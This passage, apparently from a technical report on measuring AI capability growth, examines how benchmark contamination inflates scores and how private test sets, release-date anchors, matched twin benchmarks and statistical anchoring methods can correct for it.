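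| AI model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 11% (3 of 28) | 25% (5 of 20) |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better in the middle column. They do so only on Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI found neither of the two differences for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. The difference equals 0.4 on the logit scale, or almost nine months of frontier growth on a benchmark with slope 1, so the comparison cannot rule out inflation large enough to matter. It also cannot detect any benefit from knowing the problem statements, which OpenAI has for all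 of Tiers 1–3.

Only OpenAI has this access, so any inflation from it would differ between AI models. It would distort measured frontier growth if, for example, another developer's model led at the start of the period and an OpenAI model led at the end.

Testing a closed AI model means sending the questions to its developer's computers, even if the tester shared nothing with the developer in advance. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, calls the set it uses for these tests "semi-private". It requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and it disables web search because a search could carry the puzzles onto the web. It still acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time. It reserves another set, which only a few trusted parties can access, for its public competition.

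Such leakage is a particular problem for the anchor because it builds up. Each new AI model that takes the test exposes the questions again, so later models have had more opportunities to benefit from a leak. ARC Prize therefore watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles are becoming exposed. Like the contrast between A and P, this gap would not reveal inflation that rises equally on both sets. When measured in percentage points, it also shrinks as scores near the top of the range, even if nothing leaks. Two sets that are 1 apart on the logit scale give scores of 73% and 50% in the middle of the range but 98% and 95% near the top.

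An AI model may have trained on a test even if the test is hidden while the model works. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, grades some work by rules that the task instructions leave out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to recall its instructions for a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, it listed all four vocal ranges that the grading program checks. A model might guess some conventional rules, but the increase suggests that the newer model's training data included the tests.

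### Errors that secrecy does not prevent

A completely secret benchmark can still have nonzero inflation terms. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

Wrong reference answers can make growth look smaller than it is. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, so that an AI model gets credit for only four fifths of the problems it solves. A weak model that solves 20% scores 16%, and a strong one that solves 80% scores 64%. The true gap between them on the logit scale is 2.77, but the gap between their scores is 2.23. The strong model loses more on this scale, so its inflation term is more negative, and a researcher who assumes I = 0 will underestimate growth by about a fifth.

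Even when a test set has not leaked, an AI model can find a way round a problem's intended difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no AI model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows AI models to look up papers, and finding the right one is a useful skill. But if the problem is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, the score also reflects skill at finding papers.

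The software around an AI model can matter more than either of these. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 62.7% on the semi-private set with software that lets it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that uses the developer's own method of preserving its earlier reasoning. A researcher could measure growth with either setup and get very different results from the same secret questions. Using one setup for all AI models makes the scores comparable but may hold newer models back. Before assuming I = 0, the researcher therefore has to decide whether capability means what an AI model can do with minimal software or with the best available.

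### Private twins of public benchmarks

Some researchers write a private set of questions to match a public benchmark as closely as possible. If the private set has the same difficulty and slope as the public one, an AI model that has benefited from leaked questions should score higher on the public set, and the difference between the two scores measures that benefit.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, worked out a strict version of this method. They built what they call a retro-holdout for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and wrote the new questions without help from language models. The new set had to pass four tests of similarity:

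- **Difficulty.** AI models trained before TruthfulQA came out should do equally well on both sets. Three such models differed by 1 to 3 percentage points, within the margin of error.
- **Machine classification.** The researchers trained a small language model to tell the sets apart. It was right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
- **Human judgement.** People saw three questions, two from the original and one from the new set, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%.
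- **Meaning.** Software converted each question into numbers that represent its meaning. The questions in each set had to be about as similar to one another as questions drawn at random from the two sets combined.

Haimes and colleagues then tested twenty AI models, some of which scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the twin. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. If an AI model scores 66% on the public set and 50% on the twin, the difference on the logit scale is 0.66, which at slope 1 is more than a year of frontier growth.

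Passing the four tests means only that the researchers found no difference between the sets. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on difficulty was 7 to 8 points, about half the largest gap they later measured. Those older models were also weak, and two sets that are equally hard for weak AI models may not be equally hard for strong ones. The researchers also measured the gaps at only one point in time. Correcting a growth rate requires knowing how the gap changes from one generation of AI models to the next, so researchers would have to run the twin repeatedly while keeping it secret. Parts of this twin went online in January 2024, so they can't use it to test AI models trained after that.

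GSM1k, a re-creation of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, shows why the similarity tests are needed. Its creators reported accuracy drops of up to 13% on the new questions. Haimes and colleagues applied their tests to GSM1k and found evidence that its questions are distinguishable from the originals, so some of the drop may be due to differences between the two sets of questions rather than leaks of the originals.

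Newer re-creations cover harder tasks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the comparison with these tasks and reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These are drops of 0.63 and 0.89 on the logit scale. The changes may have made the tasks harder, which would lower both scores without any inflation. Subtracting the smaller drop from the larger removes this shared effect, provided that the tasks kept their slope, and leaves 0.26. This difference estimates how much more inflated Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the original tasks is than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, but with 89 tasks it could easily be due to chance.

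*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds each private test set from six months of recent research papers in eight fields instead of imitating an old benchmark. It asks AI models to put text in order, fill gaps or predict what comes next. Using recent papers limits the time for leaks, but one batch may be harder than another. Comparing last year's models on last year's batch with this year's models on this year's batch would therefore mix growth in capability with a change in difficulty. To avoid this, testers need to run both generations on the same batch.

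### What a twin cannot detect

A twin, which consists of new questions of the same type as the original test's, detects whether a model has memorised particular questions. It is unlikely to detect practice on that type of question, because the practice would probably raise the model's scores on both tests.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an AI model whose developers publish that data, for near-duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found near-duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The developers had filtered the data for test questions, but common filters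 mainly detect matching text, and the best one the researchers tried removed only 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

To measure the effect of such examples, they then split several benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or near-duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. The unseen half is in effect a perfectly matched private test set, because the questions were divided at random.

| Training material | Before training | Half used in training | Unseen half |
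|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies, MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Exact copies, MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| Near-duplicates, MuSR | 66.0% | 86–88% | 86–88% |

On MBPP, a matching test set of unseen questions would have exposed the problem, because the model did 14 points better on the questions it had seen. But on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, the model gained more than 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves. A researcher comparing the two halves would have found a gap of less than one point and concluded that the benchmark was clean.

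Those experiments used many duplicates. In a more realistic one, the researchers mixed in four near-duplicates of each selected MuSR question per 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. The three AI models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained on clean data. Olmo 3 scored 62% rather than 51%, a difference of 0.47 on the logit scale, or about ten months of frontier growth at slope 1. Part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training, so the benefit of the near-duplicates may be smaller. The effect also varies by benchmark, and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, near-duplicates barely helped or even lowered accuracy.

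The creators of ARC-AGI think something similar has happened to their own puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can now overfit a private set without seeing it if it resembles the public one closely enough. Their test presents each puzzle as a grid of numbers and mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to them. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material. Chollet and colleagues believe this helps the model solve the private puzzles, but they cannot say by how much, or whether any developer intended it.

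The more closely a private test set matches a public benchmark, the better it isolates the effect of leaked questions, but the more its scores also benefit from AI models practising for that benchmark.

### Unrelated private benchmarks

A private benchmark with a different style of question avoids this problem. If practice on MuSR raises scores only on MuSR, scores on an unrelated reasoning test should stay flat, showing that the gain is narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues included such control benchmarks. Scores on MuSR rose by 20 points, while those on TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories, did not move. But Olmo 3 was close to guessing on TrueDetective to begin with, so its score might have stayed flat even if the training had improved its reasoning. In programming, by contrast, training on near-duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%. We can't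 tell from the scores whether the model had become a better programmer or the two benchmarks reward the same kind of practice.

An unrelated benchmark may also measure a different mix of skills. Suppose knowledge grows by 0.3 a year and reasoning by 0.7. A public benchmark that weights knowledge at 0.8 and reasoning at 0.2 will show growth of 0.38 a year, while a private one that weights knowledge at 0.6 and reasoning at 0.4 will show 0.46. Neither is inflated, but a researcher who treats the private one as the standard will conclude that the public one understates growth by 0.08 a year.

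*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this risk in a simulation, where true capability is known. Six simulated developers compete for customers over 40 rounds. Each has a level of capability in six areas, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, and invests in the areas that seem to raise its benchmark scores. Users' satisfaction depends on the developers' true capabilities and on what the users need. The paper compares a world where all 13 benchmarks are public with one where all are private, and measures the gap between each benchmark's scores and the satisfaction of the users it is most relevant to.

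Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 and widened it on three, including Clinical Reasoning. That benchmark's public version mainly rewards knowledge, while the private version gives more credit to reasoning, in which the developers had invested heavily. Scores went up on the private version although the AI models had become no more useful to clinicians. When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only whether the benchmarks were private, the gap did not widen consistently from run to run on any of them.

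The researchers built the difference in weights into the simulation, so it doesn't show how often real private sets have this fault. When they applied the private weights to the capabilities that developers had at the start, the predicted change was in the wrong direction on three benchmarks. The weights had their later effect only after developers had spent years improving some areas more than others. Two sets can therefore give similar results when a researcher checks them but diverge later, and a similarity test on older AI models would not reveal this.

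Educational researchers have long used an unrelated test to check gains on another test. In the 1990s, Kentucky reported large gains on its state test, whose results had consequences for schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined how much of those gains reflected real learning and how much was inflation. They mainly compared them with Kentucky's gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with little at stake for schools, which were much smaller. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* later made the same comparison for Texas, after researchers had noticed an odd relationship between state scores and the results of other tests they had given in a few schools.

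This check works because teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for NAEP. It still assumes that NAEP covers what the state test was meant to teach, since a state could make real progress on material that NAEP leaves out. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) examined NAEP itself in *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains*, looking for changes in differential item functioning (DIF) on its mathematics questions between 1990 and 2000. They compared five states with high gains and five with low gains against the other states.

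AI has no close equivalent of NAEP. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI keep their questions private, but developers announce their results on both with every major release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, reports the model's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to prepare for a test, but they still have a reason to try. A closer equivalent would be a private benchmark whose results developers never learn or don't want to advertise.

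### Covering the whole period

The anchor also requires a benchmark that distinguishes AI models throughout the period of interest. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, GPT-5.4 Pro 38% and GPT-6 Astra 98%. Epoch AI updated the problems during this period, so the three scores are not all for the same set. The last score also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. The updated Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and going from 39 to 40 correct answers adds 0.7 to the logit, which is more than a year of frontier growth at slope 1.

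To cover a longer period, researchers have to link several private benchmarks. Each new benchmark has an unknown difficulty and slope, so at least two AI models of different capability need informative scores on both it and the previous one. Each benchmark also has to be clean and measure the same capability as the last. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, partly to replace exposed puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games, while the earlier versions were static puzzles.

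Inflation can distort measured growth even if testers replace a private benchmark often. Suppose that capability grows by 0.4 a year and that inflation on every private benchmark rises by 0.1 a year from the day testers first use it. If they replace the benchmark every year and link the new one to the old through AI models tested on both, each benchmark and the whole chain will show growth of 0.5 a year. Each replacement removes the accumulated inflation, but inflation then rises at the same rate on the new benchmark. Yearly replacement would help if leaks took longer than a year to reach training data, or if the testers ran all the older AI models on each new benchmark as soon as they had written it.

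## Assuming no inflation before a benchmark is released

If an AI model came out before a benchmark's questions were written, the model cannot have trained on them, even if the benchmark is now public. A researcher can therefore assume that such models have no inflation on the benchmark, while allowing any amount of inflation for models that came out after it.

### What the release date fixes

The anchor is

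I = 0 for every AI model released before the benchmark

A model that comes out together with the benchmark also counts, because its training was already over. In the earlier table of three AI models and three benchmarks, benchmark A came out with the first model and benchmark B with the second. Suppose a researcher has only these two public benchmarks and knows that both slopes are 1. The calculation then goes as follows:

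1. The researcher sets the first model's capability to 0, which is only a scale convention. This model has no inflation on either benchmark, so its logits of 0 on A and −1 on B give difficulties of 0 and 1.
2. The second model has no inflation on B. Its logit there is −0.5, so its capability is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and capability grew by 0.5 in the first year.
3. A was already public when the second model came out. The model's logit on A is 0.8 and capability explains 0.5 of it, so its inflation on A is 0.3.
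4. The third model came out after both benchmarks. Its logits show only that capability plus inflation is 1.6 on A and 1.3 on B. A capability of 1.0 would fit, but so would 0.5 or 1.3.

Testers can therefore use B to measure growth in the first year but not in the second. To measure the second year, they need to run the second and third models on a benchmark that came out no earlier than the third model. Suppose they write benchmark N in year 2, its slope is 1, and the two models get logits of −1.2 and −0.7 on it. Growth in the second year is then 0.5, so the third model's capability is 1.0, and its inflation is 0.6 on A and 0.3 on B. If N's slope is unknown, the testers can find it by running N on the first model too, because they already know that the first two models' capabilities differ by 0.5.

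The assumption of no inflation before release identifies growth between two AI models only if testers have run both on a benchmark that came out after them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Benchmark A has only one pre-release model, whose score sets A's difficulty but doesn't measure growth.

Assuming no inflation before release also resolves the age-period-cohort problem, in which steady inflation looks the same as growth. If inflation starts at the release date r and then rises by λ a year, logits rise by γ a year before release and by γ + λ a year afterwards. On B, they rise by 0.5 a year before release and 0.8 a year afterwards, so λ is 0.3. Adding κt to every capability now changes the predicted scores, because the pre-release inflation terms are fixed at zero and cannot cancel it. Two models that predate the same benchmark are enough to determine growth for the whole period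 if it is constant, but if growth can vary, each stretch of time needs its own pair.

### Running old models on new benchmarks

Evaluators should therefore run every new benchmark on older AI models as well as the latest ones. Existing data collections contain few scores for models released before the benchmark. In Zhu's data, for example, most of the benchmarks that link generations of models are older than nearly all the models.

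*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to following the rule. It runs AI models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each contest, and had tested more than 50 models on seven contests from 2025. But it stops testing a model once the developer releases a strictly better version. This saves money and keeps the leaderboard readable, but removes the older models from the pairs that the anchor needs.

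Their results for HMMT, a university-organised contest held in February 2025, include several models that predate it. GPT-4o scored 5.8% and o1 scored 48.3%, a rise of 2.7 on the logit scale. Neither model can have trained on the contest, so under the anchor the whole rise counts as capability growth. At slope 1 that would be about five years of frontier growth, although the two models came out less than a year apart. HMMT may have a steep slope, and o1 belongs to the first generation of reasoning models, which improved especially in mathematics. A single contest therefore cannot show how fast general capability is growing, even when its questions could not have leaked.

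New benchmarks are also often too hard for old models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.7% on HMMT, or two correct answers in 120 attempts. A third correct answer would have raised its logit by 0.41, as much as nine months of frontier growth at slope 1. Testers who want to compare older models therefore need easy new benchmarks. Newly written school-level problems would be as free of inflation as research-level ones, and much more informative about models from 2023.

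Even with suitable questions, one new benchmark gives as rough an estimate as one private benchmark. With the scatter that Zhu estimated, averaging over twenty new benchmarks of slope 1 would leave a standard error of 0.14 on the difference between two models, or a quarter of a year's growth, even if the scatter is independent. The newest models also can't be assessed this way until later benchmarks are released, so the most recent growth is always the last to be identified.

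### What human test-takers can fix

Human results on a test provide another way to measure its difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues use them to compare the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a qualifying contest for the US mathematics olympiad. If contestants are equally able in both years, any change in their results reflects a change in difficulty. Many AI models did better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores and the human results would predict, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the gap was about 40 points. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

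Human results alone cannot determine an AI model's inflation. Suppose contestants find AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 equally hard, and an AI model scores 65% on the 2024 contest and 50% on the 2025 one. The difference, 0.62 on the logit scale, is the model's inflation on AIME 2024 minus its inflation on AIME 2025. It equals the inflation on AIME 2024 only if inflation on AIME 2025 is zero, which the release-date anchor assumes for models that predate the 2025 contest. Similarly, if human test-takers had established the difficulties of A and B in the table, the third model's capability plus inflation would still be 1.6 on A and 1.3 on B, and the human results could not show how much of either sum was inflation.

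The human comparison is valid only if contestants' ability and preparation stay the same from year to year, and if what is hard for people is also hard for AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Human results are therefore more useful for comparing two editions of one contest than for comparing different kinds of benchmark.

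An older AI system can serve as the fixed test-taker instead. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) tested 12 language models on 16 classification datasets. The models were more likely to beat a strategy of always picking the most common answer on datasets that predated their training data than on newer ones. To check whether the newer datasets were simply harder, Li and Flanigan measured how accurate earlier language models were after training on each dataset's own examples. That accuracy was unrelated to the dataset's release year, which makes rising difficulty an unlikely explanation.

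### The AIME shift test

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used the release date to look for inflation on AIME 2025. They compared it with MATH-500, an older set of competition problems. Every AI model in their data came out after MATH-500, so all of them could have inflated scores on it. Only models from after 6 February 2025 could have trained on AIME 2025. The researchers fitted

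logit(AIME 2025) = a + b × logit(MATH-500) + s × post + error

where "post" is 1 for models released after that date and 0 for the others. The terms with a and b predict a model's AIME result from its MATH-500 result. The coefficient s is the amount by which the later models exceed that prediction.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues kept only the range of MATH-500 scores where both groups had models, which left 90 observations. The estimated shift was positive, with a p-value of 0.15, so a shift at least this far from zero would occur by chance 15% of the time if there were no real shift. They conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflation, but they cannot rule out a modest amount. If the test was two-sided, the 95% interval runs from a little below zero to about 2.4 times the estimate.

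The capability formula shows what s measures. Both scores depend on the same capability, so the MATH-500 result can stand in for it. Dividing s by the slope of AIME 2025 then gives

(inflation on AIME 2025 among later models) − (change in inflation on MATH-500 from earlier to later models)

The anchor sets the earlier models' inflation on AIME 2025 to zero, but it doesn't constrain their inflation on MATH-500, which was released before any of them. If inflation rose by 0.3 on both benchmarks, s would be zero. MATH-500 scores can be inflated, but the average inflation has to be the same in both groups.

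The table shows how large an error this can cause. Suppose a researcher tests B for inflation by using A as the comparison, with both slopes known to be 1. The logit on B minus the logit on A averages −1.15 for the two models before B's release (−1.0 and −1.3) and is −1.3 for the third model. The estimated shift is therefore −0.15, although the third model's inflation on B is 0.3 in the account that the anchor supports. Inflation on A also rose, which hid the inflation on B. If the researcher uses P instead of A, the estimated shift is 0.3, the correct value.

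The regression can also err in the other direction. MATH-500 scores measure capability with some noise, which makes the estimated b too small. If the later models are more capable on average, the regression then attributes some of their capability to s. Restricting the comparison to overlapping scores reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a capable model that scores low on MATH-500 by chance still looks weaker than it is.

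### Difference-in-differences

The shift test is similar to difference-in-differences, a method used in economics. To estimate how a higher minimum wage affects employment, economists might compare the change in employment in a state that raised it with the change in a neighbouring state that did not. They use the neighbouring state to estimate what would have happened without the increase, which relies on the parallel-trends assumption that employment in the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel.

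For benchmarks, publication corresponds to the wage increase, AIME 2025 to the affected state and MATH-500 to the neighbour. The assumption is that results on the two benchmarks would have kept the same relationship if nobody had published AIME 2025. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate b from the data, so the two logits do not have to rise by equal amounts. But the assumption would fail if MATH-500 inflation changed, or if a new training method helped more with long, difficult problems than with short ones. Reasoning models became common around the time of AIME 2025. If their training raised AIME results more than MATH-500 results, s would be positive without any leak.

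Economists usually check whether the two states moved in parallel before the policy. The same check works on pre-release models. In the first year of the table, the comparison benchmark B rises by 0.5. A rises by 0.8, so it fails the check, while P also rises by 0.5 and passes. Passing is reassuring, but inflation on the comparison benchmark could still change later.

If parallel trends hold, the method estimates how inflated later models' scores are on the newly published benchmark. Subtracting this inflation from their scores gives the growth in capability across the release date, without the need for a newer benchmark.

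### Questions older than the benchmark

All of this assumes that models released before a benchmark have no inflation on it. The benchmark's release date is the wrong date to use if its questions were already online. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its tasks from software problems reported on GitHub that developers had already fixed in public, so a model could have trained on a fix before the problem became a test question.

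Inflation can depend heavily on the age of a benchmark's individual questions. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) treated the training cutoffs of GPT models as a natural experiment, using problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming. The models' success depended on when a problem was published and how popular it was on GitHub. A benchmark compiled in 2026 from problems published in 2020 may therefore already be inflated for every model trained since 2020.

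New contests can also repeat old ideas. Balunovic and colleagues found online versions similar to eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most were easier problems, and the researchers judge that they do not affect the overall results. That is plausible for strong models, which would solve easy problems anyway, but less certain for GPT-4o, whose score of 11.7% on AIME 2025 corresponds to three or four problems. If familiar problems helped GPT-4o more than its successors, measured growth would be smaller than real growth.

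Benchmark authors can leak their own questions before publication. Li and Flanigan noticed that later GPT-3 models did unusually well on FOMC, a dataset released after OpenAI had collected the models' training data. The dataset's creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those queries to update its models. This is a guess about one dataset, but many benchmark authors also test models on their questions before release.

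Rewriting source material into new questions may protect a benchmark from inflation. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had an AI model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight AI models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs, although they should have scored lower if having seen the papers helped. On fill-in-the-blank questions copied from the abstracts of some of the same papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' inability to connect a rewritten question with the paper they saw. If they are right, assuming no inflation before release is safer for rewritten questions than for copied ones, and the lack of a drop after the cutoff doesn't show that the source material was absent from training.

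### Practice before release

Developers can prepare an AI model for a type of question years before a particular benchmark exists. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of this preparation on 56 base models. Their regression resembles the shift test but predicts scores from the computing power used in training instead of from another benchmark. At equal computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant.

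Memorised questions are unlikely to be the main cause. Newer models showed no such advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), in their usual form, but the advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Newer models would probably have the same advantage on a new multiple-choice benchmark, and the release-date anchor would count it as growth in capability.

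The finding does not imply that AI models had stopped improving, because it compares models with equal computing power and developers have kept using more of it. Answering multiple-choice questions well is also a real skill, but few people would regard it as evidence of broader knowledge.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) proposes a way to equalise practice without a separate training set. Each model trains on one example with its answer, then on the benchmark's questions without answers, where it is rewarded for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. Reported scores for specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, were on average 27 points higher than the base model's. Most of that gap disappeared after this training. In a separate check, models did almost as well on a half of MATH-500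 that they had not practised on, so the base model had not simply adapted to the particular test questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead, so familiarity did not explain all of the original differences.

Testers could give old and new models the same practice before running a new benchmark on both. They would need to train the models, which is difficult with closed ones. The results would also measure what each model can do after practice, which may be more than its users get.

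### Training cutoffs and release dates

A model released after a benchmark was not necessarily trained on it. According to *Test of Time*, the training data of o4-mini ends in June 2024 and that of DeepSeek-R1-0528 in July 2024. Both models came out after AIME 2025, but their main training data predates it by at least six months. Using a model's release date as the cutoff is therefore cautious, since it discards some scores that are probably uncontaminated.

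This caution weakens the shift test. If half of the models in the later group had not been trained on AIME 2025, the estimated shift would be only half the inflation of those that had. Dividing the models by training cutoff would make the test more sensitive and let the anchor cover more models. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in March 2023, but Li and Flanigan list its training data as ending in September 2021, so benchmarks released in the eighteen months between may also be uncontaminated for that model.

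Stated training cutoffs are less reliable than release dates. Developers may use newer data in the later stages of training, and they may update a closed model without changing its name. A model's exposure to new material also builds up gradually. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which tests knowledge of recently changed facts, found that some models' scores fell even before the stated cutoff, probably because little had been written about the newest facts by then. Inflation may likewise start slowly after a benchmark's release. The assumption of no inflation before release would still hold, but the change in the score trend would be harder to detect.

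### Questions chosen because models failed them

Pre-release inflation can also be negative. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* from 2,500 expert-written questions. They first tried each proposed question on several frontier models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test and went on to human review. When the benchmark was released, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. They say that such low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

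Selection makes the questions harder for every AI model, which doesn't affect the anchor because the difficulty term absorbs it. But selection also puts the models that did the filtering at an additional disadvantage, because it removes every question they happened to get right and keeps questions they happened to get wrong. Suppose a filtering model scores 5% on the finished benchmark, and an equally capable model that took no part in the filtering scores 12%. The filtering model's inflation term is then −0.95 at slope 1. If a later model is 0.55 units more capable, it will score 19%, and a researcher who assumes no pre-release inflation will measure growth of 1.50, nearly three times the true value.

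Removing questions that the filtering models answer correctly can make growth among those models look too small. Stronger models lose more correct answers, which pushes weak and strong models towards the same low score. The measured trend is then too flat before the benchmark's release and too steep afterwards, which could be mistaken for an acceleration in AI progress.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports signs that earlier language models were at a disadvantage on test sets whose writers had tried to make those particular models fail. A researcher can avoid the most direct effect by excluding the models used to filter a benchmark's questions when estimating growth from it. But close relatives of those models may share their weaknesses, so the cleanest comparison is between two models that predate the benchmark's release and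 were neither used to filter its questions nor descended from a model that was.

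## Constraints shared across benchmarks

Researchers can use private test sets and release dates to identify particular scores as uninflated. If they can't vouch for any particular score, they can instead make an assumption about the benchmarks as a group, for example that most have no inflation.

### Assuming that most benchmarks are clean

Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions whose DIF is 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose two AI models come out a year apart, capability grows by 0.5 between them, and inflation on five benchmarks with slope 1 grows by the same amounts as the DIF in that example. The logits then rise by 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3. The researcher sees only these rises and has to decide how much of each is capability growth.

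The median rise is 0.5, which is the true growth rate. Taking the median is equivalent to using an L1 penalty, which selects the growth rate that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the five changes in inflation. That sum is 1.4 if growth is 0.5, and 2.6 if growth is 1.3. The table compares the median with two other assumptions, and every row fits the scores exactly.

| Assumption | Growth rate | Change in inflation on the five benchmarks |
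|---|---|---|
| Most benchmarks are clean (median) | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Inflation averages zero (mean) | 0.78 | −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32, 0.52 |
| The fifth benchmark is clean | 1.3 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 |

Anchoring on the fifth benchmark shifts every estimate by 0.8. Estimated growth is then more than twice the true rate, and the three clean benchmarks appear to understate the newer model's capability.

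The median works here only because three of the five benchmarks are clean, which cannot be checked from the scores. If inflation had also grown by 0.4 on the third benchmark, the median estimate of growth would be 0.9.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, derive exactly when the L1 penalty recovers the true values. If all slopes are equal, it does so when more than half of the questions are free of DIF. Fewer are enough if DIF goes in both directions. For example, with two clean benchmarks, four that overstate growth and four that understate it, the median is still correct because equal numbers of errors fall on each side. But inflation mostly raises scores, and if it only raises them, more than half of the benchmarks must be clean.

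When slopes differ, the clean questions need more than half of the total slope, because Chen and colleagues measure DIF in logits, which gives steep questions more weight. Suppose the three clean benchmarks in the example have slope 1 and the two inflated ones have slope 2. The clean ones then have three sevenths of the total slope, and the L1 penalty gives a growth estimate of 1.1, although most of the benchmarks are clean. Penalising inflation in capability units would give the correct 0.5. The choice of units can therefore change the answer, even though both penalties are based on the assumption that inflation is rare.

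Chen and colleagues mainly improve how uncertainty is measured. Older methods use the answers to select the clean questions and then use the same answers to test the rest, which makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. Their method avoids this selection by using the L1 condition to fix the shift between the two groups' abilities, the only thing the answers leave undetermined. This gives valid confidence intervals and p-values if the condition holds. If most questions have DIF in the same direction, the method can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

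They consider the condition reasonable for exams, where experts review the few questions with DIF and revise or remove them. Benchmarks get less of this upkeep, and a leaked question can remain in the training data of every later AI model. Developers also pay attention to most well-known benchmarks. In a list of 41 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues mark 26 for which at least one of eight major developers has published a score. If inflation follows developers' attention, clean benchmarks are a minority. *The Price of Intelligence* is consistent with this, since it found DIF in most of the linking benchmarks it could test.

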